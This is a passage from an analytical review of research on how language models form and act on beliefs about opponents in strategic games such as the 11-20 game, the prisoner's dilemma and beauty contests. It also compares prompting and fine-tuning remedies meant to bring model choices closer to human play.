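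The prisoner's dilemma results are weaker evidence of what GPT-4 had learned. Mutual cooperation gave each player 8 points and mutual defection 5, while a lone defector got 10 and the other player nothing. Against a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the remaining nine, GPT-4 cooperated once and then defected nine times. Akata and colleagues describe this as unforgiving, but GPT-4 scored 90 points, and it would have scored only 72 by cooperating in every round.

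However, GPT-4 also cooperated for all ten rounds with a program that always cooperated, and scored 80 points when it could have had 100. All of these moves fit the simple rule of cooperating until the other player defects and then defecting forever. GPT-4 could have followed that rule without working out what kind of opponent it had. It could use a description of the opponent, though. When Akata and colleagues told it in advance that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in every round. It returned to cooperating when they told it that other players sometimes make mistakes.

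### What the 95% figure measures

GPT-4 gave its predictions in answers to questions. Sobotka and colleagues looked for the same gap in both models' stated beliefs and the beliefs they decoded from the models' activations with probes. They tested the models on a three-player form of poker, repeated 2×2 games, and The Chameleon, a word game in which players try to identify the one person who doesn't know a secret word.

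In the repeated games, the payoffs were random numbers between 0 and 10. The opponent chose between two moves, A and B, with fixed probabilities that the model had to estimate from earlier rounds. Sobotka and colleagues decoded the model's estimate, calculated the best response to it, and compared its expected payoff with that of the model's own choice. For Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, the best response had a higher expected payoff in about 95% of games. Best responses to the models' stated beliefs also had higher payoffs than the models' own choices.

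The 95% counts any improvement, however small. The comparison uses the probabilities that a model assigns to its two moves, so a model that chose the better move 99% of the time would still lose a little in almost every game. The size of the loss is more informative. Llama's choices earned 34% of the gain that perfect play offers over random play, which is what a player would earn by picking the better move about 67% of the time, whatever the stakes. The best response to the decoded belief would have recovered 96% of the gain that Llama missed.

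Much of this loss comes from games in which the model's best choice doesn't depend on what the opponent does. When payoffs are random, a player has such a dominant strategy in about half of all games. The paper's sample prompt is one example, in which B earns the model 9.6 or 7.9 points and A earns only 4.2 or 4.4. Since acting optimally would have raised payoffs in 95% of games, those games must include most of the ones with a dominant strategy. There the models failed to compare payoffs, which is a more basic mistake than ignoring a belief about the opponent.

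Llama's choices partly reflect a preference for the letter A. It often gave the best response to the decoded belief a probability above 90% when that option was called A, but a much lower probability when it was called B. The preference stayed with the letter A when Sobotka and colleagues switched the order of the options.

The decoded belief is also simpler than the word "belief" suggests. Counting how often the opponent has chosen each move is enough to estimate a fixed probability, and a linear formula applied directly to the game record did almost as well as the probe. The models had this count available and often failed to use it, although the prompt gave one reason not to rely on it by warning that players might change their strategies.

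Sobotka and colleagues also tested whether the decoded belief influences the move. They altered the model's activations to make it represent a different opponent, then checked whether its choices moved towards those it makes against such an opponent. In the repeated games, this happened in about 70% of trials, against 50% by chance. For gpt-oss in the poker game, the result was close to chance. The decoded belief therefore has a weak effect on the move.

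The gap is smaller in a newer model. In 8.5% of games with two moves and 28.1% of games with three, GPT-5.4 mini, released in March 2026, would have received a higher payoff by playing the best response to its own stated belief. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing before they answered, mostly had no preference for a letter. The results show better estimates of opponents and less bias, but Sobotka and colleagues didn't report payoffs for those two models, so it's unclear whether the gap has closed.

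### Beliefs that stop changing

A model can also start with a sensible belief and then respond too little to new evidence. In one set of games, Sobotka and colleagues told the models that the opponent was one of two types. In their example, the first type plays A 28% of the time and the second 63%. Each time the opponent plays A, the model should therefore multiply the odds in favour of the second type by 63/28, or 2.25.

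In the early rounds, the beliefs decoded from Llama changed by about the right amount. Later they changed too little, as if each A multiplied the odds by, say, 1.5 instead of 2.25. By round 10, the correlation between the actual and correct changes in the three open-weight models' decoded beliefs had fallen to less than half its initial value. The stated beliefs of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also deteriorated, but more slowly.

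Under-reacting in later rounds does little harm in these games, because the opponent never changes and the early rounds often reveal its type. It would matter more against an opponent who cooperates for ten rounds and then starts to defect.

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) shows how a wrong belief can form and survive. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small reasoning model, played 250 prisoner's dilemma games of 30 rounds each. It saw only the last ten rounds and had to work out which of five programs it was facing. After each sentence of its chain of thought, the researchers measured which opponent the model thought it was facing and which move it was about to make.

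| Program | Behaviour | Best reply | Point in the chain of thought where the model's belief settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | Defects every round | Defect | 29% |
| Always cooperate | Cooperates every round | Defect | 40% |
| Random | Cooperates half the time | Defect | 67% |
| Grim | Cooperates until the model defects once, then always defects | Cooperate, until it has been provoked | 82% |
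| Tit for tat | Cooperates first, then copies the model's last move | Cooperate | 88% |

The model's choice of move typically didn't settle until 98% of the way through. Its belief also tended to change before its intended move did, which fits with the model using its belief to choose.

A wrong belief about the opponent didn't always lead to a worse move. The model identified the random program only 26% of the time, but gave the best move an average probability of 87%, because it tended to defect when unsure and defecting is the best reply to random play. Against tit for tat, the same tendency lost it the chance of mutual cooperation. In almost half of the rounds, it concluded that it was facing a different program, often the one that always defects, and then defected too. In 94.6% of the rounds that ended with the wrong answer, it had reached the right one earlier in the same chain of thought.

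The model's own moves helped to create this mistake. Once it defects, tit for tat defects in return, and after ten rounds of mutual defection the visible record is the same as if the opponent always defected. The model can't tell the two programs apart by reasoning about that record, so it would have to cooperate once and see how the opponent responds. With the payoffs that Akata and colleagues used, the model loses 5 points by running that test. If the opponent is playing tit for tat, mutual cooperation then earns 3 points more per round than mutual defection, so the model recovers the loss after two further rounds.

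The researchers also found that the model expressed less confusion as the game went on, whether or not its belief was correct. A model that grows more certain has less reason to run such a test. Its moves alone would suggest that it assumes other players are selfish, although it had often considered that they might not be.

### Opponents described and opponents observed

Zhang and Sarkar compared two ways for a model to learn how deeply an opponent reasons, either from a description in the prompt or from a record of 30 past moves.

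They measured depth in action and depth in words. In their version of the 11-20 game, players request a number from 50 to 70 and receive it, plus 24 points for requesting exactly 2 less than the opponent or 8 for exactly 1 less. Level 0 is therefore a request of 70, level 1 is 68, level 2 is 66, level 3 is 64, and so on. A model that requests 64 has a depth in action of 3. If it writes in its chain of thought that it expects the opponent to request 66, its depth in words is also 3, one more than the level it expects. A difference between the two measures would reveal a belief-action gap.

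The table shows how often the models chose the move that Zhang and Sarkar counted as correct. Each cell gives the percentage with a described opponent, then the percentage with an observed one.

| | 11-20 game | All-pay auction | Demand game | Ring game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49 / 81 | 54 / 14 | 49 / 2 | 41 / 61 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 91 / 91 | 93 / 10 | 84 / 1 | 86 / 64 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 89 / 90 | 88 / 14 | 88 / 3 | 71 / 66 |
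| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 90 / 81 | 91 / 18 | 87 / 1 | 87 / 55 |

(In the all-pay auction, every bidder pays their bid, including the losers. The ring game is the five-player game described earlier.)

When the prompt described the opponent, three of the models were usually right. Sonnet 4.6 played one level too low whenever the correct depth was above 4. Each best response it worked out was correct, but it stopped after too few of them. Above depth 4, the prompts also named the opponent's level directly instead of describing how sophisticated it was. Sonnet may have counted the levels differently, so its lower scores are weak evidence of shallower reasoning.

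Playing against an observed opponent should be easier in one respect, because the model doesn't have to reason through all the levels. If the record shows an opponent repeatedly requesting 58, the model only has to subtract 2. All four models responded well to observed opponents in the 11-20 game, but they almost never chose the "correct" move in the demand game.

The scoring may account for some of the models' poor results. Zhang and Sarkar generated the past moves with quantal response, so the opponents made mistakes. The figures in the table come from the most precise setting, λ = 10, at which they say a history reliably reveals the opponent's level. But they scored as correct the best response to an opponent who makes no mistakes, which can be quite different from the best response to the opponent in the record.

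In the demand game, two players each claim a number from 1 to 20. If the claims add up to 20 or less, each player receives what they claimed. Otherwise the player with the lower claim gets 80% of it and the other gets nothing. A level-2 opponent should claim 18, so the correct reply is 17. But under the formula that generated the records, this opponent claims 18 only about 43% of the time and usually claims less otherwise. Claiming 17 against this opponent earns about 5.8 points on average, while claiming 14 earns about 10, so a model that responded well to the moves it saw would have scored zero for accuracy.

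The same problem affects the clearest belief-action gap in the study, which is that the models play the level-0 move against the deepest opponent even after identifying that opponent. In the 11-20 game, they requested 70 when the move counted as correct was 50. If the opponent is certain to request 52, requesting 50 earns 74 points and requesting 70 earns 70. But requesting 50 is worth the risk only if the opponent requests 52 at least 83% of the time. Under the formula, this opponent does so only about 76% of the time, so requesting 50 earns about 68 points on average and 70 was the better choice. A depth stated in words shows which move a model expects, but not how sure the model is of it.

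The models also made mistakes against the simplest opponents, which didn't reason about other players at all. The correct reply to these opponents was a single best response. The models identified them accurately in their chains of thought, but then played several levels deeper than they should have. Someone who saw only the moves would have concluded that the models overestimated their opponents.

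Zhang and Sarkar also looked for statements in the chain of thought about what the opponent expected the model to do. Every model was more accurate in trials with such a statement. Sonnet 4.6, for example, was right in 40% of trials with one and 19% of trials without. Their figures don't support their claim that the better models made these statements more often. Sonnet made them in only 6% of trials and was right about 21% of the time overall, while DeepSeek made them in 66% and was right about 18% of the time. Models may also have made these statements more often in easier trials, so the comparison doesn't show that thinking about the opponent's expectations improved accuracy.

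### A fixed expectation can look like learning

Learning should be easier to detect against a very simple opponent. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) compared people with six models in repeated rock-paper-scissors against two bots. Except after ties, one bot always played the move that had won the previous round, and the other always played the move that had lost it. The table shows average wins minus losses.

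| | Bot repeating the winning move | Bot repeating the losing move |
|---|---|---|
| **People** | **+2.0** | **+6.4** |
| **Average of the six models** | **+4.5** | **−6.4** |
| GPT-4o | +12.3 | −6.3 |
| o1 | +5.3 | −6.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −3.7 | −5.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +7.0 | −20.3 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| Claude 3.7 | +6.0 | +0.7 |

Both bots are equally predictable, so a player who learns patterns should beat both. People did, and so did Claude 3.7, though it barely beat one of them. The other models either lost to the bot that repeated losing moves or, like DeepSeek-V3, lost to both. Zheng and colleagues concluded that models adapt less well than people.

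People's better results may partly reflect a habit of repeating a move that has just won. Against the bot that repeats losing moves, this habit wins every time, because if paper beats the bot's rock, the bot plays rock again and loses to paper again. Against the other bot, it leads only to ties.

The opposite results for most of the models could come from always expecting the winning move to be played again. After rock beats scissors, a player who expects this chooses paper. That beats the bot that repeats rock but loses to the bot that repeats scissors, and the player keeps losing until its expectation changes. DeepSeek-R1's results come closest to this pattern. Its wins against one bot would look like learning to someone who hadn't seen its losses to the other.

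## Can prompting or fine-tuning correct the assumption?

To play well against people, a language model has to forecast their choices accurately and choose the best response to its forecast. A remedy that improves only one of these steps may not improve the model's results. Many proposed remedies instead aim to make the model choose as a person would.

The 11-20 game shows how different the two goals can be. *General Social Agents* reports that 32% of the 108 students in the original experiment requested 17 shekels, 30% requested 18, 12% requested 19 and 6% requested 20. A player who requests 17 gets 17 shekels, plus a bonus of 20 if the other player requests 18, so the average payoff against these students is 17 + 0.30 × 20 = 23 shekels. The table applies the same calculation to other ways of playing.

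| Way of playing | Average earnings against the students, in shekels |
|---|---|
| Always request 20 | 20.0 |
| Always request 19 | 20.2 |
| Copy the students' distribution of choices | 20.3 |
| Play the equilibrium | 20.3 |
| Always request 18 | 20.4 |
| **Always request 17, the best response** | **23.0** |

A model that imitated the students perfectly would earn only 0.3 shekels more than one that always took the safe 20. (The data come from too few students to show that 17 is better than 16, which earns 22.4.) *BehaviorBench* also suggests that imitating people does little to improve results, since the model that chose most like people won only 2% of its beauty contests.

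### Simulating each opponent

*K-Level Reasoning* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) uses a series of prompts to have a model predict the other players' moves and then respond to them. Suppose GPT-4 is choosing for Ann, one of five players in a repeated game where each player picks a number. With K = 1, GPT-4 reads the rules and the record of past rounds, then picks Ann's number. With K = 2, it first predicts the next number of each of the other four players from that player's record, using a new conversation for each. It then receives the four predictions in a final prompt and picks Ann's number.

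With K = 3, GPT-4 first predicts what Ben expects from his own four opponents, then predicts Ben's number. If run exactly as written, the procedure takes one prompt per choice for K = 1, five for K = 2 and 21 for K = 3.

The bottom layer is the model's unaided answer rather than a fixed rule such as choosing 50. K therefore counts steps above an answer that may already involve some reasoning about others.

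Zhang and colleagues tested the method in two five-player games, each lasting ten rounds. In "guess 0.8 of the average", the players choose numbers from 1 to 100. In the survival auction, they receive $100 a day and bid for enough water for only one of them. The highest bidder gains 2 health points, and everyone else loses one point for each day they have gone without water. If the highest bid is tied, nobody gets the water. Players start with 8 points and drop out when they reach 0.

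In each test, one copy of GPT-4 used one method and played against four copies that all used another. The table shows each method's average result across all seven kinds of opponent.

| Method | Win rate in the number game | Rounds survived in the auction | Thousands of tokens per number game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0.16 | 6.5 | 15 |
| Reason step by step | 0.42 | 7.4 | 25 |
| Act as a game expert | 0.41 | 7.6 | 19 |
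| Learn from a review of earlier rounds | 0.24 | 4.8 | 41 |
| Draft an answer, then criticise and revise it | 0.37 | 7.7 | 152 |
| Predict the opponents and choose, in one answer | 0.40 | 6.2 | 32 |
| **K-Level Reasoning, K = 2** | **0.65** | **9.0** | **125** |

(The paper's main results give 0.32 for step-by-step reasoning, but the win rates behind that average come to 0.42, the figure in its cost comparison.)

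Ties count as wins in the number game unless all five players choose the same number, so evenly matched players can win more than 20% of rounds. When all five players used the same method, the tested player won between 23% and 54%. K-Level Reasoning's 65% is 11 points above the top of that range.

A prompt that only asked for a prediction first did no better than ordinary step-by-step reasoning, although Akata and colleagues' similar prompt had improved GPT-4's play in the Battle of the Sexes. K-Level Reasoning produced more accurate predictions from the first round onwards, and very accurate ones in the second half of the game. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the separate conversations, each of which lets the model concentrate on one opponent's record.

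K-Level Reasoning probably won more often because it made better use of earlier rounds, not because it reasoned more deeply at the start. Counting steps down from 50, Zhang and colleagues put GPT-4's first-round choices at a depth of 1.18 with K-Level Reasoning (K = 2) and 1.25 with step-by-step reasoning. These results therefore provide little evidence about games that people play only once.

### Would it work against people?

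The simulated and actual opponents were both GPT-4, which should make the forecasts unusually accurate. Against an opponent that answers directly, K = 2 is close to running that opponent's own prompt in advance. Zhang and colleagues tested the method against simple programs but not against people.

| Opponents' rule | Direct answer | K-Level Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose 40 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
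| Choose about 40, with random variation | 0.44 | 0.77 |
| Go down by steady steps | 0.05 | 0.48 |
| Go down by steps that differ between players | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Repeat the last round's target | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| Repeat the last target, with random variation | 0.06 | 0.18 |

The method can therefore forecast players unlike GPT-4 if they follow a regular pattern. In the last row, it won about a fifth of the time, as expected among five evenly matched players, and three of the other methods did equally well. People's choices also vary a lot, so this row may indicate how the method would do against people better than the overall average does.

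For a one-off game against people, K = 2 works only if the model predicts their choices accurately. If it expects them to choose as it would, the method can make an error worse. GPT-4o's average guess against people in Kim's beauty contest was 20.7. If it expected everyone else to choose that number, its best response would be about 14, much further from the winning guess of 24 against Nagel's students with p = 2/3. The method could help in the 11-20 game. GPT-4 requests 19 without it, so K = 2 would lead to 18 and K = 3 to 17, the best response to the students. But K = 5 would lead to 15, which earns only 16.2 shekels.

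The user has to set K, and a higher value isn't always better. In the number game, raising K from 2 to 3 increased the win rate from 0.52 to 0.60 against opponents using K = 2, but lowered it from 0.82 to 0.77 against opponents that answered directly. Those differences are small for tests of 100 rounds each. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a player does best by going one level deeper than the opponent.

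They also compared the model's depth with people's. With K = 3, GPT-4's first guess averaged 32.8, a depth of 1.89, which they describe as close to the 1.91 of newspaper readers who had played with p = 2/3. But a player would have to reason more deeply than the readers to beat them. If the readers reasoned equally deeply with p = 0.8, they would average about 33, and the winning guess in a group of five would be about 25. For laboratory students, whose depth was 0.87, the winning guess would be about 31, so GPT-4's guess would do better against them than against the readers.

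In the prisoner's dilemma, raising K moved GPT-4 towards equilibrium. Two players with K = 1 both cooperated in all ten trials, while two players with K = 3 both defected in all ten. Zhang and colleagues present this as stronger rationality, but defection is the best choice whatever the other player does, so the change doesn't show that GPT-4 got better at forecasting the other player's move.

### Roles, languages and examples

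In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could stand in for people in experiments. Between February and April 2024, they had eight models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, play the 11-20 game 1,000 times each. They compared the amounts the models requested with those requested by the 108 students in the original experiment.

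Every model's distribution of requests differed significantly from the students'. Most students requested 17 or 18, while all the models except GPT-3.5 mostly requested 19 or 20. GPT-3.5 averaged 15.5, and its requests were more spread out than the students'. The choices therefore looked too shallow for every model except GPT-3.5, whose choices looked too deep.

Gao and colleagues then tried several ways of making the choices more like people's. The table shows how far the resulting choices remained from the students' distribution, measured by Jensen-Shannon divergence. Here, the divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 0.69 for distributions with no choice in common.

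| Change | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| "Human player" role | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| "Rational player" role | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Prompt in Chinese | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Three example answers from 18 to 20 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Three example answers from 11 to 13 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Access to the original paper | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Fine-tuning on the students' choices | 0.01 (GPT-4o) | 0.03 |

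GPT-4 requested 19 every time, regardless of the role description. GPT-3.5 mostly requested around 15 in both roles, so calling it a human player made it less like the people in the experiment. Its requests also depended strongly on the language of the prompt, averaging 15.1 in Spanish and 18.1 in German under the same rules.

Detailed personal descriptions didn't help either. Gao and colleagues collected choices from another 143 people in the United States, along with their age, education, income and other characteristics. When they gave the models these descriptions, the models' choices became neither more varied nor more human-like.

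Examples changed the models' choices much more, usually by drawing them towards the numbers in the examples. Claude 3 Opus averaged 17.1 after examples of 18, 19 and 20, and 13.9 after examples of 11, 12 and 13. A researcher could use such examples to make a model appear to reason at almost any depth. GPT-4 was an exception. It averaged 12.5 after the examples of 18 to 20, perhaps because it continued the chain of undercutting explained in them.

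Some failures came from misreading the payoffs rather than from beliefs about people, so a better forecast of the opponent wouldn't fix them. Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet sometimes explained their choices as if requesting one shekel more than the other player earned the bonus, when the rules require one less. GPT-3.5 said the most it could earn was 12 shekels plus the bonus.

### Training on the answers from one game

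As the table shows, GPT-4 came much closer to the students when it could look up passages from the original paper before answering, a method called retrieval. The paper contained the students' results, so GPT-4 could look up the same results it was being compared with. Its distribution still differed significantly from theirs.

Fine-tuning on the students' choices worked better. Gao and colleagues built a training set of 108 answers with the same distribution as the students' choices, and reconstructed the reasons for those answers from descriptions in the original paper. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o's choices no longer differed significantly from the students' (p = 0.34), but GPT-3.5's still did (p = 0.01).

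This was the only successful imitation in the study, and it doesn't show that GPT-4o learned how people reason. The training and the test used the same game and the same set of human choices, so the model could succeed by repeating the frequencies of those choices. When Gao and colleagues repeated the test later, the fine-tuned model's average had risen from 17.4 to 17.9. The divergence between its two sets of answers was 0.06, four times the divergence between the first set and the students' choices.

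Gao and colleagues report no test of the fine-tuned models on the two variants of the game, and say their results don't show how GPT-4o would handle new situations. GPT-4 without fine-tuning also requested 19 in both variants. In one variant, every request below 20 pays the same amount before the bonus. Gao and colleagues write that people's choices didn't change significantly in this variant, but in the original data the share of people requesting 19 rose from 12% in the basic game to 40%. A model that had only memorised the answers to the basic game would not reproduce this change.

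Fine-tuning would also barely help a model compete. GPT-4 earns 20.2 shekels against the students by always requesting 19, and a model that imitated them perfectly would earn 20.3. To do better, a model would have to use what it learned to predict their choices, and then request 17.

### Training on millions of human choices

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, tested whether a model trained on many experiments learns something that carries over to new ones. They built their model, Centaur, by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B on 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychological experiments. They left the original parameters unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15% of the original number. Training took about five days on one specialised processor.

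Only a few of the reported tests involve strategic games. In one, Centaur took the place of human participants whose task was to predict another player's moves in four economic games. The other player was either a person or an artificial agent whose moves had matching statistics. Centaur predicted 64% of the people's moves correctly but only 35% of the agent's. The human participants had also found the agent harder to predict.

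Binz and colleagues present this as evidence that Centaur behaves like a person. The 64% is encouraging for a model that has to play against people, but a model that learns to predict as people do could also learn their mistakes about one another, such as expecting too little reasoning in the beauty contest. Training a model on people's choices and then calculating the best response avoids this problem.

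Centaur also matched people's behaviour in six kinds of experiment absent from its training data, including one on economic games, where models without the fine-tuning did so less consistently. But when Gao and colleagues tested it in the 11-20 game, its choices differed significantly from the students', with a divergence of 0.20. This was closer than GPT-4 came without help, but not as close as GPT-4 came with access to the original paper. They also asked Centaur to explain its choices, which may have put it at a disadvantage because it was trained only to predict human responses.

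### Fitting a mixture of reasoning levels

In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton used the same 108 choices that Gao and colleagues used for fine-tuning, but changed only the prompts. On its own, GPT-4o requested 19 in 87% of its answers, so they wrote ten descriptions of players, such as "You vary between a 1, 2, and 3-level thinker", and ran GPT-4o 100 times with each.

They then searched for the mixture of descriptions whose combined choices came closest to the students'. If P is the students' distribution and P_i is the distribution produced by description i, the task is to choose the weights w_i that minimise

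distance(P, w_1·P_1 + … + w_10·P_10),

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. The resulting mixture gave 47% of the weight to the player who varied between levels 1 and 3, and 34% to one who varied between levels 0 and 5. A player who picked low numbers at random received 11%. The description "You are Homo Economicus", the perfectly rational person of economic theory, received none.

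Manning and Horton tested whether the mixture could predict people's choices in games they hadn't used to fit it. They measured prediction error with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 for a perfect prediction and has no upper limit.

| Version of the 11-20 game | GPT-4o alone | Fitted mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version, used for fitting | 2.70 | 0.30 |
| Requests below 20 all pay the same before the bonus | 0.93 | 0.15 |
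| Requesting 20 also earns the bonus against 11 | 0.95 | 0.28 |

As a check, they also fitted mixtures of descriptions unrelated to strategic reasoning. Historical figures and personality types hardly improved the fit, even in the basic game. A set of players who always chose particular numbers fitted that game perfectly but did worse than GPT-4o alone in both variants. Such a set in effect memorises how often each number was chosen, so a good fit in one game is weak evidence that a mixture will fit others.

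The fitted mixture also reduced prediction error by 53% to 73% for 955 people playing four new games with different number ranges. In two of these games, it predicted the new participants' choices better than the original students' results did.

For a much broader test, Manning and Horton varied the payments, number ranges and bonus rules to define 883,320 games, some rewarding coordination and others competition. They drew 1,500 at random and usually had about three people play each. On average, the mixture gave the moves people made 1.54 times as much probability as GPT-4o alone did, 1.48 times as much as the cognitive hierarchy model with τ = 1.5, and 1.38 times as much as Nash equilibrium.

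These gains look less impressive when the mixture is compared with a forecast that treats every move as equally likely. The mixture gave people's actual moves only 1.22 times as much probability as that forecast did. By this measure, GPT-4o alone, the cognitive hierarchy model and Nash equilibrium all predicted worse than the equal-probability forecast. The move with the highest probability in the mixture matched the person's choice 24% of the time, which is useful in games with up to about 20 possible moves but leaves a lot of uncertainty.

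Their method can also address a model's mistakes about what people want. In games about sharing money, Manning and Horton put numbers for traits such as self-interest into the prompt and adjusted them to fit human choices. They report that this also substantially reduced prediction errors in new games.

### Training towards equilibrium

Some researchers fine-tune models to play better by the standards of game theory. *Strategy, Not Payoffs* (2026) describes an experiment with 49 small open-weight models of at most 3 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tune each model separately on 15 games, using 20,000 generated examples, and then compare its choices in all 15 games with the Nash equilibrium.

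A computer can generate such examples cheaply, without any human participants, but they teach the model what the equilibrium is, not what people do.

Even a model trained to find the equilibrium may not reliably find it in new games. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* found that one training method seemed to help a model handle payoffs drawn from a new distribution, but in repeated training runs the advantage depended on the random starting conditions and the prompt format. The size of the game also mattered. The success rate was 83% in games with three moves per player, even when extra text made the prompt as long as one for a game with twelve moves per player, but only 7% in games with twelve.

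### Comparing the remedies

The next table compares the remedies that try to predict, imitate or respond to other players.

| Remedy | Human data needed | Main cost | Evidence on new games | Model's payoff against people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict-first prompt | None | A prediction before each move | Helped in one game, not in others | Not reported |
| K-Level Reasoning | None | 4 to 8 times as many tokens as a direct answer | Better results in two games, against models and programs | Not measured |
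| Examples in the prompt | Three answers | A slightly longer prompt | None | Not measured |
| Retrieval | Published results for the same game | Looking up the document | None | Not measured |
| Fine-tuning on one game | 108 choices, with reconstructed reasons | A small training run | None | Not measured |
| Centaur | 10.7 million choices | Five days of training | Good in some new experiments, poor in the 11-20 game | Not measured |
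| Fitted mixture | 108 choices | Running 100 simulated players per game | Better than GPT-4o alone in 72% of the sampled new games | Not measured |

The biggest gap in the evidence is in the last column. Akata and colleagues had people play against GPT-4 but reported only the people's scores, and Yadav and colleagues tested theory-of-mind prompts only against copies of the same model.

Transfer to new games matters more than a close fit to old ones. Someone who already has a good record of people's choices in a game can calculate the best response directly, as in the 11-20 example, without a language model's forecast. Retrieval and fine-tuning on a single game worked best in games with such a record, where they were least needed. For games without one, the fitted mixture has the strongest evidence, but that evidence covers only first moves in two-player games and only GPT-4o, a model from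 2024.

A forecast from the mixture could also reduce the belief-action gap. Once GPT-4o has produced a distribution of likely human moves, a short program can multiply the probabilities by the payoffs and pick the best response, so the model doesn't have to choose the move. K-Level Reasoning leaves that step to the model, which has to compare the payoffs correctly after predicting its opponents' moves.
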